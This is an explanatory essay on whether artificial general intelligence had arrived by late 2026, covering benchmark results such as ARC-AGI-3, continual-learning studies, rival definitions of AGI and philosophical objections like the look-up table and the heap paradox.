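TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports the 100% score. Mowshowitz gives the two standard scores from November; the one for Fable 5.2 is in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

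In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next, as AGI Society explains. According to an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), the adapted setup compresses that record when it grows too long. The essay also reports that, on the environments Astra solved with both setups, the adapted one was more than three times as fast and used nearly half as many tokens. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the standard run used the maximum level of reasoning effort and the adapted run a lower one, so more effort per step does not explain the higher score.

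A harness can't solve a puzzle by itself, so the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the harness too much credit. It is fairer to say that the standard setup tests a model that forgets everything it didn't write down. People working through an unfamiliar game don't forget in this way, so the adapted score seems better for comparing Astra with them, and Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The standard score is better for comparing developers, since every model gets the same treatment. On that score, Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which the reports of a perfect score do not convey.

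### What drove the climb after 2024?

In 2021, Agüera y Arcas thought that only scale and some tweaking separated LaMDA from much more capable models. Scale continued to matter, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. But at least three things besides text prediction now contribute to capability: tools, retained working state, and reinforcement learning on reasoning.

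In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to favor the kinds of working that led to right answers. No human has to write out the solution, so the model can come to reason in ways that are rare in its training text. But it must sometimes succeed by luck, or there is nothing to reinforce. With 64 attempts, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success, while one that solves it 0.1% of the time has a 6% chance. Pretraining supplies that initial ability, which is one reason developers applied this method at scale to models that were already good.

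The pattern of fast and slow progress also points to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. The measures that sped up are mostly of this kind. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models marked philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays both results from MIT Technology Review. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Without the same tests on older models, these results show only the level of ability in 2026, not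 how fast judgement has improved. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects models to keep performing best where answers can be checked.

A second clue comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which tested Astra on questions it had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing, and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. With written reasoning and tools, METR's estimate is about a working week, roughly 60 to 160 times longer. The two sets of tasks differ, so the ratio is only a guide, but a large part of what a 2026 model can do evidently depends on the text it writes before answering. Ability without written reasoning has also grown quickly. Using data up to April 2026, the same project had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Better pretraining could explain the growth, but so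 could reinforcement learning, which changes the same weights.

Tools and retained state add ability without changing a model's weights, as the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores shows. Krakauer argues that a model with a code interpreter and a browser is a different cognitive system from the same model alone, and compares testing a model without tools to testing a literate person who is not allowed to write anything down. If he is right, some of the climb comes from the software around the models. That software also improves in small steps, many of which don't coincide with a new model release.

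The gradual view therefore explains only part of the later climb. It still explains breadth. Pretraining on text, followed by instruction tuning, made models that accept any request, so a user can give Astra an unfamiliar task in plain words. In-context learning is also still at work, more impressively than in GPT-3. In an ARC-AGI-3 environment, Astra's weights stay fixed while it works out the rules of a world it has never seen, and ARC Prize found it recording those rules in a compact symbolic notation of its own. Text prediction doesn't explain how much better models became at this kind of learning after 2024. Reinforcement learning is hard to distinguish from a new method when it doubles or triples the rate of progress, though Agüera y Arcas could classify it as "tweaking".

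Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code poses a further difficulty for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, because it is partly a return to training for tasks that engineers have chosen, which they regard as the mark of narrow AI. If its gains stayed within those subjects, the rise since 2024 would be in performance on a few kinds of task rather than in general ability. Results on ARC-AGI-3, whose private environments resemble neither school mathematics nor ordinary programming, suggest that the gains spread further, but the lack of any acceleration on WeirdML V2 suggests that they don't extend to all tasks.

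## Is doing arbitrary tasks from a prompt enough to count as general intelligence?

A system that attempts any task a user describes is general in breadth, but many researchers think general intelligence requires more. They reject different premises of the gradual view. Some deny only that language models perform at human level. Others deny that the models are general, because the tasks they do may all resemble something in the training text, and others deny that they are intelligent, however well they perform. By late 2026 the best-supported complaint was that models don't keep what they learn, which counts mainly against the claim that they perform at human level.

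### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of the claim that AGI exists in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and AI policy at the University of California San Diego. They use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Their claim is therefore bolder than that of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who did not require human-level ability. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report with readers' replies on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes them as accepting that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think people can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not.

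We conclude that other people are intelligent without looking inside their heads, because intelligence best explains how they talk and solve problems. Chen and colleagues apply the same inference to models and sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a March 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. The middle tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the top tier is revolutionary science, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that models have reached the lower two tiers.

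An olympiad medal is weaker evidence about a model than about a person because the model may have trained heavily on that kind of problem. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the same point about law exams. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply to the commentary, objects to the question itself. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so a model can have it in one sense but not in another.

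### Marcus and Davis on the lowered bar

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis answered Agüera y Arcas and Norvig within about a week, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). Marcus had earlier drawn up criteria for AGI in consultation with Goertzel and Legg, which included reliability. The models of 2023 could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or keep to the rules of chess. Marcus and Davis accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of changing the criteria so that such models would qualify. They asked Legg, who agreed, on their reading of his reply, that his Google colleagues had lowered the standard.

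Many of the critics' examples are out of date, because models now write out long chains of reasoning, run code and finish software jobs that take a person about a week. But the complaint that the bar is too low does not depend on those examples. Legg helped to coin the term "AGI", and if he meant it to include human-level ability, a system with breadth alone is not AGI in his sense, even if it deserves the word "general".

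Reliability is also disputed. In response to complaints that language models invent facts, Chen and colleagues point out that people also misremember things and assert them confidently. One commenter at Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own knowledge is thin, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Whether a system can identify its weak areas is a better test than how many errors it makes, because users can work around a weakness they have been warned about.

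Marcus and Davis also deny that breadth of use makes something intelligent. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games, and the chips turned out to be good for training neural networks and mining cryptocurrency, yet nobody calls them AGI. The example weakens the comparison with ENIAC, which was general-purpose but not intelligent. A programmer had to work out each procedure and enter it. If in-context learning is a mark of general intelligence, it must be because the model finds the procedure itself from a description or a few examples.

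Marcus and Davis make a weaker argument in the same essay. They point out that engineers in robotics, planning and game playing mostly used methods other than language models, and suggest that everyone would use these models for everything if they were really AGI. By that standard, people would not be generally intelligent either, because we use specialized tools for some tasks, such as spreadsheets for accounting.

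### Does a model find a procedure or fetch one?

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, denies that language models find procedures. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than the skills themselves. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* draws a related distinction between automata, which can do only what their programming or training prepared them for, and intelligent agents, which can use little or no new data to handle situations unlike any they have met. Chollet calls this ability extreme generalisation and argues that neural networks manage only local generalisation, to cases close to their training data.

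On this account, a trained model is a fixed store of millions of small text-processing programs, and a prompt is an address in the store. If a user asks for a pirate-style explanation of how to sort a list in Python, the model retrieves knowledge about sorting and a program for pirate style, then applies the program to the knowledge. Chollet supports this with examples where a small change to a familiar question produces a wrong answer. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The web contains many copies of the trick question in which both weigh one kilo, and the model apparently repeated the usual answer.

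Task vectors, which summarise the examples in a prompt, look somewhat like addresses of stored programs, and much of what models do with a prompt is recognise familiar tasks. But Chollet also writes that a model is "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test Chollet designed, contradict this for frontier systems. Astra acquired new skills efficiently, learning unfamiliar games and usually needing fewer actions than the median person.

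A defender of Chollet's position could answer that Astra is no longer a plain text predictor. Developers trained it with reinforcement learning, and it writes long reasoning before it acts. This answer may save the claim about text prediction, but the defender would have to give up the claim about current AI. The defender could also argue that training should count, since Astra learned a new game quickly only after training on far more text than any person could read.

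Chen and colleagues discuss this second point as sample efficiency, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects in Daily Nous that the gap between a child and a language model is too large for this comparison. She argues that a child learns to speak from so little data that it must be recognising patterns, while a model relies on sheer quantity. The chess example also depends on the assumption that equal skill means equal intelligence, which Chollet disputes. If intelligence is the speed of learning, the slower master is less intelligent.

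### Learning from unfamiliar documents

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, tested how models handle new information in documents rather than new games. Experts prepared 500 sets of documents whose contents models were unlikely to know. They invented the material, altered real facts, or used obscure and very recent sources, then wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on it. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models from 2025 solved an average of 17.2%, and GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%.

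| What the model must learn | Example | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | The law of a fictional country | 25.3% |
| A system of rules | The syntax of a new programming language | 23.7% |
| A procedure | Troubleshooting from a product manual | 23.8% |
| A pattern in data | The motion of electrons in a magnetic field | 18.1% |

Strict marking is part of the reason the scores are low. An answer must satisfy every item on a checklist, and the checklists average 16.6 items. If the items were independent, a model that satisfied each one 92% of the time would solve only a quarter of the tasks.

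Some of the failures are still serious. In one task, a user asks for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material and demands a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual lists no such command. But its alternative plan left out the airspace clearance request that the manual requires, and never specified the drone or the destination. Across all ten models, more than half of the failed answers ignored something in the documents, and at least 60% misapplied something. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

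*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve existing methods for helping models with these tasks and found that they improved little on giving the model the full documents. It also traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the documents, where most were stated explicitly, so hidden requirements don't explain the failures.

The rise from under 1% to about 20% is good evidence that models can learn new facts and rules from a prompt, though not dependably. It is weaker evidence against Chollet, because applying the law of an invented country may take only familiar skills of legal reading. Dou and colleagues say that the knowledge in their tasks is new but the reasoning is not. Finding a pattern in data comes closer to what Chollet means by adaptation, and the ten models averaged only 11.8% on those tasks.

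### General over which tasks?

Models may also seem more general than they are because users mostly choose tasks that people write about, and models learned from what people write. In practice, "arbitrary tasks" may mean tasks that people write about.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds this dependence into a mathematical definition. The basic measure of a system's generality is its average performance over tasks drawn at random from a stated distribution:

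```
generality = Σ p(task) × performance on that task
```

Here p(task) is the probability of drawing the task, and the system must stay within a stated budget of time, computation and data. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of office requests and 20% of problems that involve discovering a law from measurements. The same model's generality is 87.5% if nine tasks in ten are office requests, and 57.5% if the two kinds are equally common. Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the distribution and the budget.

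Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy a system's status as AGI. The proof mixes in a task that the system fails, but this shows only that a tiny change can disqualify a system already at the limit of tolerated failure. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks and a system fails on 4%. If a share η of the new distribution consists of tasks the system always fails, its failure rate becomes 0.04 + 0.96η, which exceeds 10% only when η is above 6.25%.

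The dependence on a distribution is harder to escape, but it affects people too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, infers from this that even humans do not have general intelligence. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says that evolution gave humans a very specialised intelligence, suited to survival. He cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem.

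Suppose a learner has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and must predict whether the next is 0 or 1. Half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so every method of prediction is right half the time. A learner can do better only if the sequences it meets have some regularity and it tends to look for that kind of regularity.

LeCun also argues that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. This shows that people perform badly at chess compared with machines, but a person can also learn bridge or bookkeeping, which the gadget can't.

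Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses "general" to mean general learning, the ability to acquire new knowledge in any domain (quoted in Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). This definition avoids LeCun's objection. The theorems average over every conceivable problem, including an enormous number with no pattern. The domains that people study do have patterns, so a single system could learn all of them without contradicting the theorems.

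Hassabis and LeCun also disagree about how to build more capable machines, although both expect machines to match humans eventually. LeCun thinks large language models are a dead end. Hassabis disagrees and is sure they will be a key component of AGI, though he thinks one or two further breakthroughs are probably necessary.

### Learning that lasts

Continual learning is one of the breakthroughs Hassabis has in mind. When a model works out a rule from a prompt, its weights don't change, so it starts the next conversation without the rule. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that a technique for changing the model itself over time "has not been cracked yet". He considers this an important gap because he regards learning as close to a defining feature of AGI. Even Agüera y Arcas concedes that longer prompts have not given models long-term memory.

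Developers work around the problem by saving transcripts or notes and putting them into later prompts. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark whose creators include researchers at University College London, describes both approaches with one formula:

```
(new weights, new notes) = U(old weights, old notes, experience)
```

U stands for whatever procedure does the updating. In most current systems, it changes only the notes. The exam's creators count this as continual learning, while Hassabis wants the weights to change too. If updating only the notes worked equally well, the difference would hardly matter to a user, so researchers have tried to measure how well it works.

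*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives models long series of related jobs in six fields. In one series, the model answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The model can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering what it found earlier. Halfway through, the tables change and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

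A strong model might score well without learning anything, so the researchers also ran each system with its memory wiped after every job. They then calculated what share of the possible improvement came from memory:

```
gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)
```

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history of earlier jobs in its prompt, gained 25.4%. ACE, which updates a playbook of lessons after every job, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Models often kept mistaken early conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

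Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. The leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* is more mixed. With GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 gained 22%, compared with 19% for keeping the full history in context, although Mem0's overall score was lower. Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for some of the tasks, so it is unclear how far a gain of a quarter falls short of what people would achieve.

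*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, uses 120 series of five professional assignments. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. Later assignments draw on files, methods and users' preferences from earlier ones. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second attempt after a failure.

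Those two figures don't show how much it learned. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would pass 46% of them and complete 24% of the series, almost exactly the observed result. But if the later assignments are harder, an agent might need to learn just to keep its chances constant. The gain that Asawa and colleagues measured is therefore better evidence about learning, although the exam is closer to a real job.

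Lasting memory may not be necessary for intelligence. David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, compares models to people with neurological deficits such as Korsakoff's syndrome, who may not recall earlier conversations. Duffy does not think such deficits make a person any less generally intelligent. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence requires durable learning by definition. It gives little support to the claim that models perform like people, because someone with severe amnesia would also struggle to learn a new job.

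### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects Chen and colleagues' inference from behaviour to intelligence. In a comment at Daily Nous, he imagines a table that pairs every possible typed input with a suitable reply. A machine that looked up its answers in the table could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent, because the people who filled in the table did the thinking.

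Nobody could build the lookup table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this and replies that his point is conceptual. He argues that if an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, then intelligence does not consist of behaviour.

He seems to be right, so defenders of the gradual view have to give up the premise that how a system works is irrelevant. But they can still make the weaker claim that behaviour is evidence of intelligence. A language model has far too few weights to store a table of replies, so it must compute its answers in some more compact way. Researchers have traced parts of that computation, and in small networks they have found mechanisms that work on sequences the network never saw in training.

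Maudlin's second argument is that the same behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in one case and poor evidence in another. A shopper can usually recognise fruit by sight, but should stop relying on sight after learning that many people make convincing imitations. Developers trained language models to continue human text, so human-sounding text from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same text from a person. This is a strong objection to the Turing test, but it is weaker when the result can be checked independently of how human it seems. For example, a program that runs correctly does its job regardless of who or what wrote it, unlike imitation fruit, which can't feed anyone.

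In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison between people and models is unfair for another reason. We don't fully know how human minds produce behaviour, but we do know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without assuming that they are intelligent.

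Saying that a language model "predicts tokens" describes what training rewarded and what the model outputs, but it doesn't explain how the network gets from an unfamiliar game to a correct account of the rules. Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary, told Johnson that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Even a full explanation wouldn't rule out intelligence, because people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists explained every human thought in terms of neurons.

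### Goals and bodies

Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, suggests that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues admit that models don't set independent goals, but deny that intelligence requires it. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine answering every question accurately but only when asked. Conner objects that this reply needs far more detail and argument.

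Results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken Conner's objection, because a model has to discover the goal before it can pursue it. But the game's designer chose that goal, and someone had to start the game. If general intelligence includes deciding what is worth doing, success in the game is not enough to demonstrate it.

Chen and colleagues consider it anthropocentric to require a body for general intelligence. They point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it talked to them by radio. Conner replies that Hawking did have a body, and that those who think embodiment matters usually mean feedback from an environment, which many kinds of body could provide.

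Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, so they can't consistently dismiss an ability as irrelevant merely because it is human. The alien might be highly intelligent and still fail their definition if some cognitive tasks require controlling a body. Chen and colleagues could avoid the problem by counting only non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, but then their claim would cover drafting a contract or writing software and not driving a car or nursing a patient.

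## Could any date for the arrival of AGI be the right one?

People who think AGI has arrived have put the date anywhere from about 2019 to September 2026. Part of that spread comes from people using "AGI" to mean different things. The rest comes from vagueness, since even under a single definition there may be no exact point at which a steadily improving system begins to qualify. Agreeing on a definition would therefore not guarantee a date.

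### The dates so far

Agüera y Arcas gives the earliest markers, the Winograd results of about 2019 and LaMDA in 2021, though he denies that AGI arrived at a single moment. In 2023 a Microsoft team that had tested an early version of GPT-4 reported "sparks" of AGI, an early and still incomplete form of it. Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that critics largely accepted the team's account of what GPT-4 did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

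The economist Tyler Cowen dated the arrival of AGI to 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. His test, in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), was "I know it when I see it". In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he wrote that o3 easily beat people on a vast range of topics, and that he didn't mind if others declined to call it AGI. Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called the argument "half-assed". A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3 on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, took the 3% score as conclusive evidence against Cowen, but added that a high score would not have shown o3 to be AGI. These two claims are consistent if solving unfamiliar puzzles is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. Cowen had not said what AGI requires, so his critics had to supply a requirement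 before they could show that o3 failed it.

*AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, said that an AGI should be able to reason about new things, make plans, achieve goals (including some it sets itself) and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a person can do. The post judged that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both released on 5 February, met these requirements well enough to count as "minimum viable AGI". It also questioned whether the declaration should have come earlier, when Opus 4, GPT-5 or Claude Code was released, since those systems were worse on every criterion but did not clearly fail any.

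Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that on 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to judge whether GPT-6 Astra qualified, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then declared that AGI had arrived, according to Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration of the year. Between the two, on an August earnings call, he dismissed the milestone as senseless.

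| Proposed date | System | Proposer | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2019–2021 | Language models up to LaMDA | Agüera y Arcas | Breadth, including tasks the makers never chose |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Microsoft researchers ("sparks" only) | Near-human results in many fields |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | Cowen | Recognition on sight |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 | Author of *AGI is Here* | Reasoning, planning, pursuing goals, attempting most tasks |
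| March 2026 | AI agents such as OpenClaw | Huang | The agents' success with users |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Brockman, Huang | None stated |

### Heaps, borders and clouds

One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never seems to turn it into one. Applied repeatedly, that rule implies that ten thousand grains aren't a heap either, which is false. Philosophers call this the heap paradox, or sorites.

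Suppose a developer releases a thousand versions of a model, each very slightly better than the last. If no single update can turn a system that isn't AGI into one that is, the thousandth version isn't AGI, however capable it has become. Agüera y Arcas can't accept that conclusion, because he thinks AGI exists. Small steps therefore show at most that nobody can say which one crossed the boundary, not that no boundary was crossed.

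Some philosophers hold that a vague word has an exact boundary which we cannot discover. Others hold that a range of boundaries is acceptable, and that a statement is definitely true only if it is true for every boundary in that range. If the minimum for a heap can acceptably be set anywhere from 50 to 200 grains, 20 grains are definitely not a heap, 500 definitely are, and 100 are not definitely either. On this second account, 1997 is definitely the wrong date for AGI, because Deep Blue could only play chess. A future system might satisfy every reasonable definition of AGI. It would then be definitely true that AGI exists, but no date for its arrival would be definitely right.

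OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He is right that the term is poorly defined, but it still has meaning, because some cases are clear. Nobody applies it to a pocket calculator, and nearly everyone would apply it to a system that could do any desk job and learn new ones as people do. Chen and colleagues, who think any exact threshold is arbitrary, rely on clear cases of this kind.

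In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared progress towards AGI to driving towards a region whose borders are in dispute. Two passengers going west from New York to the American Midwest might disagree about whether the Midwest begins at the Ohio border or in Indiana. They can agree about exactly where the car is, and that it is getting closer, while disagreeing about whether they have arrived. By Chicago, both agree that they are in the Midwest.

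A commenter on *AGI is Here* passes on a different comparison, from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which friends hike up a mountain into cloud. The air gets misty, then visibility falls to almost nothing, but no single step takes them from outside the cloud to inside it. Irving's passengers may each have a sharp line in mind, though in different places, whereas Ord's hikers may agree completely about what a cloud is and still find no line.

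Dates for AGI suffer from both problems. The gap between LaMDA and Astra in the table comes mostly from differing definitions, since Agüera y Arcas asks only for breadth while others also ask for human-level performance. The forum author applied the same four criteria throughout but still hesitated between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, because the boundary is vague, like the edge of a cloud. A cloud seems to have a clear edge from far enough away, so historians may one day give AGI a conventional date. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect.

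More evidence about what models can do would reduce uncertainty about their abilities, but it might not settle what counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued that some words cause endless dispute because they praise as well as describe, and suggests that "intelligence" is partly like this. Aguilera Briones also took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and learning efficiency. Under economic definitions, it couldn't be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and judged the results, so the groupings are open to challenge,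 but regrouping seems unlikely to produce a single answer.

### Levels instead of a yes or no

One response is to measure a system's progress toward AGI rather than ask whether it is AGI. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed measuring the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, according to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework grades a general system by how well it performs on most cognitive tasks.

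| Level | Standard on most tasks | General systems at that level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | None |

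The models of 2023 could write a short essay as well as a typical skilled adult, but Morris and colleagues placed them at level 1 because they were much weaker at mathematics and at getting facts right. The framework also puts rival definitions of AGI on one scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition falls at level 1 and Legg's at about level 2. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", which is closer to level 4. People who accept the scale can agree that a model is at level 1 and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

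But each level has its own threshold. A system that beats the median skilled adult on 60% of tasks is Competent if "most" means more than half, but not if it means nine in ten. Even with a fixed percentage, the result depends on which tasks are included. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they could classify systems only approximately without a standard set of tasks.

### Ten abilities and one score

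*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more specific list of ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The paper, whose 33 authors include Marcus, requires an AGI to have at least as broad a range of mental abilities as a well-educated adult, and to be at least as skilled in them. It takes the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human mental tests.

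| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Extending the total scores in a straight line doesn't give a reliable date for AGI, because the score for storing memories would never reach 10 by the same method. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, which would put a total of 100 in early 2029, but both models scored 0 for storing memories.

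Even that zero depends on whether saved notes count as memory. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says it is a detail whether a model keeps its memories in its weights or on a scratchpad. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, call using very long prompts in place of lasting memory a "contortion" that hides a weakness. Yet one of their test questions asks a model to recall the user's grocery list, which a model with a notes file could do.

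### How one profile can give three dates

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can be misleading. A system could score 90% overall with a zero for storing memories, and it would then have a kind of amnesia. It would pass a test that required an average of 90% but fail one that required a modest minimum on every ability.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the average and the minimum as two ends of a range. For n abilities with scores s, the general formula is

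```
combined score = ( (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n )^(1/p)
```

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula gives the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. As p goes to minus infinity, only the lowest score matters.

Suppose a model scores 100% on nine abilities, and its developer spends three years improving the tenth, memory storage.

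| | Memory score | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 | 50 |
| Year 3 | 90 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 90 |

With a pass mark of 90, AGI arrives in year 1 under the average, in year 2 under either of the middle rules and in year 3 under the minimum. People could therefore accept every number in the memory column and still disagree by two years about when AGI arrived.

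Fourati favours stricter rules because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, so a severe weakness in one ability can limit the whole system. For GPT-5's real profile, Fourati reports an average of 58 (a point above the published total), a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. The 16 deserves little weight, because any geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. Fourati gets 16 only by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on the size of that number.

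The choice of rule also stops mattering at 100%, the score Hendrycks and colleagues require, because a system can average 100% only by scoring 100% on everything. Their definition therefore can't hide a weakness in this way, although the 57% score can. They explain that a full score represents mastery of all the abilities tested, rather than the level of an ordinary graduate, so the bar is very high and many well-educated adults would presumably miss it too.

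### Was GPT-6 Astra the first AGI?

A week after Astra's release, AGI Society compared it with the tests researchers have proposed. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. The proposals include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and one in which a robot has to make coffee.

Astra's results varied widely across tests. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and it found no direct test of Astra for some other abilities.

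The Society also asked which system a declaration is about. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model found the proof and that Astra formalised and verified it. If one system does the mathematics and another operates the computer, neither has shown both abilities. A company's systems might therefore qualify as AGI collectively before any one of them does.

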